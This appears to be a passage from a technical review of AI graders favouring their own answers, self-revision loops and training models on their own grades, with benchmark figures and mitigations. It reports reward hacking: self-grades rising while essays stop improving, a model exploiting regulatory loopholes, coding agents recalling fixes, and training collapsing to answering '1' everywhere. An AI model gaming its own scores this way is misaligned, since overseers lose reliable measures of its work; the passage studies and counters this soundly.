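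Later evidence for this hypothesis is mixed. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open models whether they had written each answer. On code, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for answers the grader recognised as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't. On IFEval, the ratios were much closer, at 1.16 and 1.09. But a model may also claim an answer as its own because the answer looks right, so recognition could be a result of the leniency rather than its cause.

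When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the news experiments with their swap, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points *less* likely to choose their own inferior summary than another model's. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so this result depends partly on its judgement. Telling the grader which model wrote each answer also seems to make little difference. When Ansari and colleagues labelled every answer to 200 of their questions with its model's name, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15.

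Another hypothesis is that graders reward familiar text. The usual measure of familiarity is *perplexity*, which is low for text a model can easily predict, generally including its own. If familiarity were the whole explanation, a grader would treat its own answers the same as equally predictable answers from other models. Pombal and colleagues compared answers in the most predictable quarter and still found a ratio of 1.48 on code, though only 1.03 on HealthBench. Length had a clearer effect on code. The ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of the graders' own programs and 5.32 for the longest, which suggests that graders are more lenient towards their own answers when checking is hard.

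Most of these results fit a simpler explanation, that a model has the same standards and blind spots when it grades as when it writes. If it misunderstands a programming problem, it will write code that follows the misunderstanding and then, as a grader, expect that code to pass. The model doesn't need to recognise its own work for this to happen, and the same bias would extend to related models that learned from similar data. In the code experiment, gpt-oss-120B was six times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models, but nine times as likely to pass GPT-5's. Ansari and colleagues also found about the same bias towards a whole model family (1.27 places) as towards a single model, but the family average includes the model itself, so it can't separate bias towards relatives from bias towards itself. Using a sister model as the grader still looks like a poor way to avoid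 the problem.

### What reduces the bias, and by how much

Hiding the authors' names is worth doing but, as the labelled answers show, it removes very little. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to help either. Pombal and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on IFEval, and its accuracy rose from 84% to 92% while its self-preference ratio went from 0.98 to about 1.6. GPT-5's ratio stayed between about 1.5 and 1.7 at every level of effort. Roytburg and colleagues found that asking graders to reason step by step reduced the bias of some models and increased that of others, including several Qwen models. (Having a grader commit to its own answer before it sees the one it grades is a different technique.)

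The best-supported remedy is a majority vote by a panel of graders from several model families, so that a grader that favours itself has only one vote. On code, a panel from five families reduced the ratio for GPT-5's answers from 20.2 to 4.2 and the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.8 to 1.3. On IFEval, the panel reduced most of the ratios, but none of the changes was statistically reliable.

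For Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 3 27B, the panel's ratio on code fell below 0.5, meaning it caught their failures more reliably than those of other models. This may be because weaker models make more obvious mistakes. GPT-5's mistakes would then be harder to spot, so some of the remaining 4.2 probably reflects difficulty rather than favouritism.

A panel of graders doesn't remove errors that its members share. On the few criteria that every model failed, the five graders still agreed more than chance would produce, and since no answer met those criteria, some of that agreement came from passing the same wrong answers. Pombal and colleagues' estimates also describe answers that weren't trained or selected to please the panel. A developer who trains or selects answers for that purpose will eventually get ones that exploit the shared errors.

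Adding more graders does not necessarily improve the grading. Mikhailov and colleagues scored agreement with human preferences using macro-F1, which gives rarer verdicts as much weight as common ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single grader, scored 49.4 out of 100. A majority vote of the five best graders scored 48.9, and a vote of all 12 scored 45.7 because the weak graders lowered the result. A panel therefore improves fairness between model families more than it improves accuracy. Two or three strong graders, none of them related to the models being compared, are probably better than a dozen of mixed quality.

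Pombal and colleagues say that the benefit of a panel comes mainly from including accurate graders and, to a lesser extent, from variety. However, their regression explains the average of the members' individual biases, not the bias of the panel's verdict, and that average rises with accuracy. Mikhailov and colleagues' results, which concern agreement with people, are better evidence for choosing accurate graders.

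Judging one quality at a time is a remedy that takes fewer resources, but its results are less consistent. Yang and colleagues had graders choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority of the five choices. In four models with a strong bias, this reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. But LongCat-Flash-Chat's bias fell by 70%, so the average reduction for the other three must have been less than 20%. The paper also describes the baseline as a single overall choice in one place and a set of separate scores in another, so some of the improvement could come from the change of format.

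Pombal and colleagues found the opposite with checkable criteria. Graders favoured their own answers slightly more when given the criteria one at a time than when given the whole list, perhaps because a narrow question makes it easier to excuse a failure. In Mikhailov and colleagues' tests, using separate criteria made little difference on average to graders' agreement with people, and reduced agreement for every grader that also had to explain its verdicts. Splitting a judgement may help when the alternative is one overall impression, as with the everyday requests in Yang and colleagues' study, but a team that already uses a detailed list has little reason to present it item by item.

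A team can also drop the criteria on which graders disagree, which is easy when a panel has already produced verdicts. When Pombal and colleagues removed the IFEval criteria with low agreement among the 12 graders, the average self-preference fell. But removing criteria changes what the test measures. On a benchmark like HealthBench, graders are likely to disagree most on matters of judgement such as tone, so dropping those criteria may make the score fairer but leave it measuring a narrower skill. It would be safer to send the disputed criteria to human experts, who would then have far fewer verdicts to give than if they graded everything.

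## Having a model revise its work to its own grade

A developer can also show a model its own grade of its answer and ask for a better version. The model writes a draft, criticises and scores it, rewrites it to address the criticism, and scores the result, all within one session. The loop does not change the model's parameters, so anyone with access to a model can run it.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard version. The same model writes a draft, gives feedback on it and revises it, with a separate prompt for each step. The feedback has to name a specific fault and a specific change. For example, the feedback on a program that added the numbers from 1 to *n* one by one was that it was slow and that the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 would be faster. The revision prompt contains all the earlier drafts and feedback, so that the model doesn't repeat its mistakes.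 The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds (at most four in the paper's tests) or when the feedback includes a signal to stop, and the last version is the output.

The feedback step helps only if the model can spot faults that it failed to avoid when writing, which is the generation-verification gap again. The revision step then has to fix those faults without damaging anything else. The loop can add new information by running the code and showing the model the error message, or by fetching a search result. Otherwise, the model reads only its own output and the task and prompts that people wrote.

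### The gains claimed in 2023

Madaan and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks and reported an average improvement of about 20 points. The share of programs that GPT-4 sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%, but its maths score hardly changed, going from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the maths answers was that everything looked good, so there was nothing to revise.

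The largest gain was in replying to chat messages, where GPT-4's score went from 25.4% to 74.6%. The two figures add up to 100%, so they appear to be the two sides of one head-to-head comparison. An even result would be 50%, so the revised replies scored about 25 points above even, and the 49-point gap between the two figures overstates the gain.

On the programming task, most of the improvement seems to have come from the feedback. ChatGPT sped up 23.9% of programs in its first drafts, 24.8% after rewriting them without feedback, and 27.5% after rewriting them with specific feedback. Most of the gain also came in the first round. Averaged over the three models, the score on this task was 22.0% for the first draft, 27.0% after one round and 28.8% after three.

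*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives a different explanation for one of the other gains. The loop had raised ChatGPT's score from 44% to 67% on a task that required writing a sentence with a long list of given words. But the useful new information came from the people who wrote the prompts, because they had explained the task more fully in the feedback prompt than in the first one. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8%, and running the loop afterwards lowered the score to 75.1%.

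### Reasoning without outside feedback

In their main experiment, Huang and colleagues had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again. The last column of the table shows a variant used in some earlier studies, in which the researchers consulted the answer key and stopped the loop as soon as an answer was right.

| Model | Benchmark | First answer | One revision | Two revisions | With the answer key |
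|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | School maths | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4 | School maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | Common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4 | Common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Without the answer key, every score fell. With it, the model can't lose a right answer, so even random changes to the wrong ones would raise the score. Results of this kind say little about whether a model can correct itself, and a team that already has the answers has no need for the loop. GPT-3.5's collapse on common-sense questions probably came from the request to look for problems. The wrong options were plausible, and the request seems to have pushed the model towards choosing a different one. (GPT-4 answered only 200 questions per benchmark, so its 4-point drop in maths after one revision is eight questions.)

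A revision loop also uses several times as much computation as a single answer, so a fair test compares it with an alternative given the same amount. Huang and colleagues tested a related method in which copies of a ChatGPT model criticise one another's answers. On school maths, it scored 83.0% using nine responses, compared with 76.7% for a single response. But taking the most common answer from nine independent responses scored 88.2%.

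### Answers recovered and answers lost

The net effect of revising depends heavily on how good the first answers were. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the change in accuracy as

(1 − *a*)*R* − *aH*,

where *a* is the share of first answers that are right, *R* is the share of wrong answers that the revision corrects, and *H* is the share of right answers that it spoils. Revision stops paying when *a* reaches *R*/(*R* + *H*). If a model corrects 30% of its wrong answers and spoils 2% of its right ones, that point is about 94%. Below it, revising helps, and above it the few spoiled answers outnumber the corrected ones.

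Phi-4-reasoning-plus, an open Microsoft model, is an example of this. When it revised its answers to 1,319 school maths problems, it corrected 27 of the 99 wrong ones and spoiled 31 of the 1,220 right ones. It was more than ten times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, but it still had four fewer right answers after revising.

Zhang measured one round of revision for 29 open models on three benchmarks. Accuracy fell in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and benchmark, including 20 of 28 on yes-or-no questions about a text. The largest gains need some caution. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on school maths, although it changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones. A starting score of 17% is surprisingly low for this model, and some of the gain may come from first answers that were cut short or that the scoring program couldn't read.

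The wording of the request also affects accuracy. Zhang tried five revision instructions with 11 models on the yes-or-no questions, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral instruction lowered it the least, while more forceful requests to switch answers introduced more errors than they corrected.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, looked for tasks where a second pass improves a model's answers. Their clearest case was SAT, in which a model has to assign true or false to each variable in a long logical formula so that the whole formula is true. Such an assignment is hard to find but easy to check. Revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 75.6% to 93.6% and Mistral Large's from 34.6% to 65.0%, and no model changed right answers to wrong ones on more than 2.1% of the problems.

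Revision helped much less where answers are hard to check. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% of the answers and changed 9.3% from right to wrong, a net gain of 1.2 points. In Codenames, a word game with no single right answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns and scored lower as a result. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with several independent attempts using the same amount of compute, so some of the gains on reasoning tasks may come from having a second try.

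### What outside information adds

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, already do much of their checking in the first pass. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these models can improve their answers further when asked. The benchmark has 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, maths and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten criteria, and an answer passes only if GPT-4.1, the grader, judges that it meets them all. The 34 models had up to five turns and could stop earlier if they judged the answer finished.

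When the models had to find the faults themselves, their scores changed by between −2.5 and +2.6 points from the first turn to the fifth. GPT-5 rose from 27.5% to 29.1%. Lee and colleagues then gave two of the models the full checklist, and in another test told models which criteria their last answer had failed.

| What the model received | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 29.5% | 4.7% |
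| Fifth turn, no outside feedback | 31.3% | 4.6% |
| Fifth turn, with the full checklist | 75.8% | 48.2% |
| Fifth turn, told which criteria it had failed | 94.7% | 69.7% |

Both models could make the changes once they knew what to change, so the difficulty was finding the faults. When models received only half of the checklist, they fixed the points in that half but still struggled with the rest. The figures in the last two rows are probably higher than ordinary user comments would produce. Lee and colleagues derived most of the checklists from reference answers, so an item can give away part of the answer, and the grader uses the same checklist.

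Huang and colleagues' finding holds less strongly for recent reasoning models. Revising without outside feedback no longer hurts their performance much, but it also helps little on hard problems. One exception was law, where Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points.

Much like the failed criteria in *RefineBench*, a failed test or a compiler error shows that something in the code is wrong and often where. It doesn't help with faults that the tests don't cover. *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026) reports that coding agents often try to find or recall a known fix instead of working one out, so the final outside score has to come from tests and answers that the agent can't reach.

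### Missing errors in its own text

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it can't produce the right answer, or because it can but doesn't. Tsui (2025) separates these cases in *Self-Correction Bench* by putting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, which the model then continues. The errors range from "1 + 1 = 3" to faulty steps in long maths solutions.

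Tsui defines the *blind spot* as the relative drop in a model's rate of recovering from an error when the error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. The average across 14 open models without long reasoning was 64.5%. At that average, a model that recovered from 80% of errors in the user's message would recover from only 28% of the same errors in its own reply. Claude Sonnet 4, one of two commercial models Tsui tested, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

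Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none. Llama 3.3 70B had a 69% blind spot on school maths, but a version that DeepSeek trained on long reasoning recovered from slightly more errors in its own reply (92%) than in the user's message (89%). Tsui attributes the difference to training data, since ordinary training examples rarely show a writer making a mistake and then correcting it. In the models without long reasoning, adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%, which suggests that they already had the knowledge to correct the error.

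Pasting a model's draft into a new session as somebody else's work may not fix the problem, because inserted errors are different from a model's real ones. When Tsui presented models' real errors as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may not have known the right answers to the rest. The design also can't separate the effect of who wrote an error from the effect of where it appears, because a model always encounters an error in its own reply halfway through writing. And every text in the test contains an error, so the results don't show how often a more suspicious model would "correct" something that was already right.

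### When the grade rises and the work does not improve

These experiments measured the result with an answer key or a checklist. In ordinary use, the model's own grade may be the only score available, and repeated revision can make that grade less reliable. *Reward hacking* means raising the score that training or selection rewards without doing the task better. It usually comes up in discussions of training, but it can also happen within a single session, because each revision aims at a better grade.

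*Pride and Prejudice* (2024) measured how biased models from six families were towards their own output as they revised it, and found that the bias grew over the rounds. The texts became more fluent but not necessarily better as translations, and the models tended to favour text in their own style. Larger models were more resistant to the bias, and outside feedback reduced it considerably. Most of these results rely on automatic comparisons with reference texts, which measure quality imperfectly.

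*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) used human ratings instead. It started with 23 college application essays by real applicants. In each of five rounds, one copy of a model, the judge, scored the essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, and another copy rewrote it. Three people with a background in the humanities rated every version using the same criteria as the judge. No rater saw two versions from the same run of revisions.

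When GPT-3.5 both wrote and judged the essays, its scores started close to the human ones and rose well above them. The human scores levelled off and then fell in the last round. The human raters saw continued improvement only in grammar and punctuation. GPT-4 also inflated its scores, but by less, and human ratings of the later versions of its essays rose. Both models date from 2023, so the size of the effect today is uncertain.

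Pan and colleagues suspect that the judge and the writer misread the criteria in the same way because they are the same model. One of their own results suggests that this can't be the whole explanation. They had another copy of GPT-3.5 score each essay without the history of drafts and advice, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. If the rewritten essays had exploited a misreading common to every copy of the model, this copy should have given inflated scores too. The history itself seems to have inflated the grades, perhaps because a judge that has just recommended changes tends to count them as improvements.

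The gap between the judge's and humans' grades was clear when the judge and the writer could see the same number of earlier rounds, but not statistically significant when they could see different numbers of rounds. With only 23 essays in each setting, the test could easily have missed a real but smaller gap.

Asking a model directly whether it has exploited a rule doesn't work well either. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated sets of regulations, 32 of them from real rules that authorities or companies had later amended to close loopholes. They removed the amendments and trained an open model, Qwen3 30B, to score as highly as possible under the original rules. Its strategies matched 61% of the amendments, though nobody had asked it to look for loopholes. For example, it proposed booking a cheaper connecting flight, getting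 off at the stopover and carrying only hand luggage.

When Liu and colleagues then asked the model to criticise these strategies, it flagged only 37% of them as exploitative. It did well when a strategy involved an overt legal or ethical issue, and poorly when the exploit lay in a vague procedure or in the way two rules combined. They don't report how often the model flags legitimate strategies, so the 37% doesn't measure how well it distinguishes exploitative strategies from legitimate ones.

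These exploits came from training rather than from revision in one session, but the untrained model also found many of them. It matched 43% of the amendments when the researchers prompted it repeatedly with a growing list of the loopholes it had already used, and 54% when it produced the same number of strategies all at once. So a loop can produce exploits even if it never changes the model, and the model's own criticism is a weak filter for them.

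### What to log and when to stop

A team can test whether a revision loop works by running it first on a sample of tasks that can be scored independently, such as with an answer key or blind human ratings. For each round, the team needs to record the full output, the model's grade, the outside score, any new information that entered the loop and the number of tokens used. The outside score must stay out of the loop, because a score that guides the revisions is no longer an independent check on them.

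Suppose a team tries three rounds on 200 tasks with an answer key.

| Version | Average self-grade | Right answers | Recovered in this round | Lost in this round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 7.1 | 150 | | |
| Revision 1 | 7.9 | 160 | 14 | 4 |
| Revision 2 | 8.4 | 159 | 5 | 6 |
| Revision 3 | 8.8 | 156 | 3 | 6 |

The first revision is worth having, since its 14 gains and 4 losses give a p-value of about 0.02 on McNemar's test. After that, the self-grade rises by nearly another point while the number of right answers drifts down, the same pattern Pan and colleagues found with essays. The later losses are too few to show that more rounds do harm, but the team has no evidence that more rounds help, and each one costs money. It should therefore stop after one revision and use that version.

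Counting recovered and lost answers separately also shows whether the revision loop changes anything. Zhang found that OLMo-3 7B had 533 right answers before and after revision. The model explicitly chose to keep its answer on 869 of the 1,319 problems, and Zhang's procedure kept the old answer by default on another 432. At the other extreme, a model that changes nearly everything, like Claude Haiku 4.5 in Codenames, probably needs a different prompt.

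Where human ratings are expensive, a copy of the model can grade the current version without seeing the revision history. If its grades level off while the grades inside the revision loop keep rising, that is an early warning that the extra rounds are probably raising the grade without improving the work. The copy still has the model's usual blind spots, so agreement between the two grades is weak evidence of quality.

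Most tasks in ordinary use have no outside score, so the team has to set the number of rounds in advance, using the sample. Letting the model decide when to stop is risky. In *RefineBench*, models typically stopped after three or four turns, when most of their answers still failed, and the models that continued for longer did no better. If a task has real tests, the loop can reasonably continue while each round fixes more tests than it breaks.

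A team can also have the model revise only some of its answers. Zhang trained small classifiers to decide whether to request a revision, using signals from the first answer such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5 7B on the yes-or-no questions, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder 30B on questions about cause and effect, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while revising selectively left it at 56.1%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the records don't show that every classifier was tested on data not used to build it. Selective revision is worth comparing with both keeping every first answer and revising them all.

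## Training a model on its own grades

A developer can also train a model on its own grades. Unlike a revision loop, this changes how the model answers every later question. The main appeal is that self-grades are much cheaper than human ratings or answer keys. But if the grades favour a certain mistake, the next version of the model will make it more often, and that version will then grade the next round of answers.

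### Best answer against worst answer

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on its own grades. Each round of their *self-rewarding training* works as follows:

1. Have a separate, fixed model write new requests in the style of requests that people wrote.
2. Have the model in training write four different answers to each request.
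3. Have the same model grade each answer from 0 to 5 on criteria such as relevance and clarity. Repeat this three times and average the grades.
4. Pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, discard ties, and train the model to prefer the better of the two. The new version does the writing and grading in the next round.

The training in step 4 uses *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO. For a winning answer *w* and a losing answer *l*, it minimises

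−log σ(β[log(π(*w*)/π₀(*w*)) − log(π(*l*)/π₀(*l*))]).

Here π(*w*) is the probability that the model in training gives to the winning answer, and π₀(*w*) is the probability it gave before the round. β is a constant, here 0.1, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The result gets smaller when the model makes the winning answer more probable than before the round, or the losing answer less probable.

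This formula uses only which answer won, not the size of the grades. If a model grades all of its answers half a point too high, the pairs mostly stay the same, so general leniency towards its own work does little harm here. Errors do harm when they put a worse answer above a better one, as a preference for long answers can. Choosing the highest- and lowest-graded of four answers also tends to select answers with large grading errors. Averaging three grades reduces random errors but not consistent ones.

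Only two of the three rounds used the model's own grades. Round 1 was ordinary training on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 grading examples that agreed with human rankings. Rounds 2 and 3 used 3,964 and 6,942 self-graded pairs.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as grader | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average answer length (round 1 = 1) | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
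| School maths (GSM8K), graded with an answer key | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge), graded with an answer key | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |
| Agreement with human rankings when grading | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |

GPT-4 also compared successive versions directly on 256 requests. Round 2 won 55.5% of its comparisons with round 1 and lost 11.7%. Round 3 won 47.7% of its comparisons with round 2 and lost 12.5%. The rest were ties.

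Most of the evidence that training on a model's grades works therefore comes from a model's grades. GPT-4 wasn't the model being trained, but graders like it tend to favour longer answers, and the trained model's answers more than doubled in length. Yuan and colleagues also compared unlabelled answers to 50 requests themselves, and found that the model's advantage over a baseline grew with each round. This provides some support, but the sample was small and the raters had a stake in the outcome.

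Scores fell slightly on the two benchmarks with answer keys. Yuan and colleagues describe performance on such tests as roughly maintained and point out that the training requests were mostly unrelated to them. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the higher win rates are evidence of better (or longer) chat replies, not of greater general ability.

The model also became slightly better at grading, as its agreement with human rankings rose by 3 points over the two self-graded rounds. The human-ranked examples in round 1 had already raised it from 65.1% to 78.7%, so most of the improvement came from human data. Using a differently worded grading prompt had an even larger effect, lowering the baseline model's agreement from 65.1% to 26.6%.

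The process also had outside help from Anthropic's Claude 2, which compared checkpoints during training so that the researchers could decide when to stop. They left open whether reward hacking would appear, and three rounds are probably too few to tell.

### Rewarding the commonest answer

A model can also reward itself without writing any grades. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) uses a majority vote. At each training step, the model answers 16 maths problems 32 times each. A program extracts the final answers and treats the most common answer to each problem as correct. Responses that match it get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. Reinforcement learning then makes the rewarded responses more probable, and the process repeats with the updated model on the next problems.

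Rewarding a model for giving its most common answer can work because that answer is right more often than a single attempt, which is one form of the generation-verification gap. But it fails on problems where the model usually makes the same mistake. Suppose 20 of the 32 samples share a wrong answer, 8 are right, and the other 4 are wrong in different ways. Each sample's update is weighted by its reward minus the average reward of the other 31.

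| Final answer | Samples | Reward from the vote | Update from the vote | Reward from an answer key | Update from an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared wrong answer | 20 | 1 | +0.39 | 0 | −0.26 |
| Right answer | 8 | 0 | −0.65 | 1 | +0.77 |
| Other wrong answers | 4 | 0 | −0.65 | 0 | −0.26 |

Training on the vote makes the shared mistake more probable and the right answer less probable, the opposite of what training on an answer key would do. Suppose that later 26 samples share the mistake and only 3 are right. The average reward has risen from 0.63 to 0.81, while accuracy has fallen from 25% to 9%.

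If the 20 samples had instead shared the right answer, the vote would have given the same rewards as an answer key. Whether the method helps overall therefore depends on how often the majority answer is right, and on whether what the model learns from those problems outweighs what it learns from the rest.

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open maths model from Alibaba, on its own grades. They used three sets of problems separately and tested the model on recent competitions that were not in the training data. Accuracy rose at first, peaking at about twice its original level with each set. With two of the sets, MATH (12,000 problems) and older AIME competition problems (919), the model did about as well as one trained with the answer keys.

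The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 problems, mostly from a website for competition training. Here too, accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did with answer keys. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the level that training with answer keys eventually reached, and then collapsed. By step 1,200, the model was answering "1" to every problem, usually with a few meaningless words. The model trained with answer keys kept improving slowly over the same period.

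A larger model, Qwen3-14B, also collapsed on DAPO. The problem may not be limited to that dataset, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B deteriorated similarly on MATH when Shafayat and colleagues trained it for more than two passes through the problems. Some of the other results may therefore be stable only because training ended early enough.

### Why answering "1" earns full marks

The average reward for a problem is about *p*, the probability of the model's most common answer. It reaches its maximum of 1 when the model gives the same answer every time. A model that answers "1" to every problem would therefore get the same reward as a model that solves every problem, and always answering "1" is much easier to learn.

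The gibberish has a similar explanation. The vote counts only the final answer, so replacing the working with random words doesn't lower the model's score. Shafayat and colleagues included a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but its weight of 0.001 was evidently too low to prevent the collapse.

The reward jumped when accuracy fell, so a team watching only the reward would have thought that training had suddenly started to go very well. Divergence from the original model, which the penalty measures, also rose sharply at that point. A sudden rise in both is a good reason to stop and read some outputs.

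Shafayat and colleagues suspect that hard problems make the collapse come sooner. The votes on a hard problem are split, so the model can gain a lot of reward by agreeing with itself and is unlikely to gain it by solving the problem. To test this, they trained a model on only the easiest third of DAPO. It didn't collapse in three passes through these problems, and it did about as well on the tests as a model trained on all of DAPO with the answer keys. Selecting the problems with the largest majorities also worked, so choosing easy problems didn't require answer keys.

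However, the average reward on the easy problems quickly rose to about 0.9, which left little more to gain from any strategy. The researchers say the collapse could still happen with longer training.

In another experiment, the model trained on the test problems without their answers. Its samples came to agree on nearly every problem, but this time accuracy didn't collapse. The AIME 2024 test has only 30 problems, so the model could settle on a separate answer for each. Once all 32 samples for a problem agree, they get the same reward and the update is zero. The final accuracy was only slightly better than the original model's majority vote, which suggests that the training mostly taught the model to give its usual majority answer on the first attempt.

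### Knowing when to stop

The simplest protection is a small set of problems with known answers that the model never trains on. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO dataset, or about 174 problems, to test checkpoints during training. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all the test sets, so the checkpoint that did best on the small set was also close to the best on the others.

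A set of this size can't locate the peak exactly. At 40% accuracy, the standard error on 174 problems is 3.7 points, so neighbouring checkpoints will often be impossible to tell apart. But the set is easily large enough to reveal a collapse, and 174 answers take far less work to produce than 17,398. Stopping early keeps the existing gains but doesn't provide the further gains that answer keys produced on DAPO.

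A developer can also fix the labels before training so that giving every problem the same answer no longer earns a high reward. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote once on every problem and used those votes as labels throughout training. Answering "1" to everything then earned a reward only on problems where the original model had voted for "1". The results were about as good as with continually updated votes, and training was much more stable. The earlier version is a safer reference than the current one here because training can't change its votes. But the original model's mistakes also stay in the labels, so the model is still rewarded for repeating them.

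A team with no known answers could count how often the same final answer wins the vote on unrelated problems. If "1" starts winning on most of them, the training has gone wrong. This check would catch a model that gives the same answer to every problem, but not one that settles on a different wrong answer to each.

### When the best and worst answers become too similar

Training on pairs of answers can also fail because the two answers are too similar. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) put Llama 3.1 8B through four rounds of self-rewarding training. They had GPT-4o mini grade the winning and losing answers in each round, and the gap between the grades shrank to a ninth of its original size. As the model improved, its worst answers improved too, so it had less and less to learn from comparing them with its best.

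The DPO formula shows why this matters. The update for each pair is proportional to

∇log π(*w*) − ∇log π(*l*),

which is the change in parameters that would make the winning answer more probable, minus the change that would make the losing answer more probable. If the two answers are nearly the same, the two changes nearly cancel. Wang and colleagues prove, under some idealised assumptions, that the size of the update is limited by how far apart the model's internal representations of the two answers are. They also found that these representations became more similar from round to round.

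A smaller gap makes the training signal less reliable as well as weaker, because grading errors are more likely to put two answers in the wrong order. Suppose each grade has a random error with a standard deviation of half a point. If one answer is really 1.8 points better than another, the grader will order them correctly more than 99% of the time. If the gap shrinks to 0.2 points, that falls to about 61%.

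Wang and colleagues' remedy, *Temporal Self-Rewarding*, takes losing answers from the original version of the model. For each request, the original and current versions each write seven answers, and the current version grades all fourteen. The current version's best answer becomes the winner, and the original version's worst answer becomes the loser unless the current version wrote a worse one.

The researchers also previewed the next version by training a temporary model on these pairs and having it write seven more answers. If the current version graded one of those above its own best answer, the new answer became the winner. They then trained the current version on the final pairs. Because each round involved two periods of training, they ran only two rounds and compared the result with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding.

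| Llama 3.1 8B | AlpacaEval win rate | Win rate corrected for length | School maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-rewarding | 6.0% | 8.7% | 53.0% |
| Self-rewarding, four rounds | 19.7% | 19.9% | 55.0% |
| With old losing answers, four rounds | 29.1% | 25.7% | not reported |
| With old losing answers and the preview, two rounds | 29.4% | 27.9% | 56.3% |

Most of the improvement came from the old losing answers, and the preview added a little more. The win rates again depend on a model grader, this time GPT-4o. On school maths, which has an answer key, the gain was only 1.3 points. The benefit also varied between models. The uncorrected win rate almost doubled for Qwen2.5 7B, from 18.1% to 35.9%, but rose only from 32.9% to 33.7% for Llama 3.1 70B.

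Taking the losing answers from an earlier version of the model increases their contrast with the winning answers, but it doesn't make the grades more accurate. In another test, Wang and colleagues replaced the model's own grades with those of AutoJ-13B, a separate model that specialises in grading. This improved the results of both methods, but a smaller version of AutoJ did about as well as self-grading. A developer with access to a good outside grader should therefore probably use it, whether or not the losing answers come from an earlier version.

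SPIN, which Chen and colleagues published in 2024, also trains a model against an earlier version of itself, but it doesn't use grades. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, the winning answer is always one that a person wrote, and the losing answer comes from the model's previous version. Training moves the model away from its old outputs and toward the human answers. This prevents the model from rewarding its own mistakes, but it requires a human answer to every request. It also limits progress, because once the model writes as well as the people did, it has no useful difference to learn from.

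In Wang and colleagues' comparison, SPIN raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval only from 6.0% to 6.8% at best. The starting model had already trained on 5,000 answers from the same collection that supplied SPIN's targets, so it may have had little left to learn from them.

### Three sources of error in the reward

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tried to explain why training on a model's own rewards works less well than training with answer keys. They distinguish three sources of error:

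- *Noise* is the average difference between the reward an answer gets and the reward an answer key would give it. In the example with 20 shared mistakes, the vote misgrades those 20 samples and the 8 right ones, so the noise is 28/32, or 0.875.
- *Coupling* is how closely the reward follows the model's own confidence. With a majority vote, the two are completely coupled, since the model's commonest answer is by definition the one that gets the reward.
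- *Skew* is a tendency for the errors to reward wrong answers rather than to deny rewards to right ones, after allowing for how many answers are right and wrong.

Training a model on its own grades reinforces its grading errors. The rewards are accurate when the model is confident and right, but when it is confident and wrong, it rewards the mistake, becomes more confident in it, and rewards it more consistently the next time.

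One way to soften this is to make the reward equal to the share of samples that gave the same answer. In the example, the shared mistake would get 0.63 and the right answer 0.25, which reduces the noise from 0.875 to 0.58. But the mistake still gets the largest reward, so training reinforces it.

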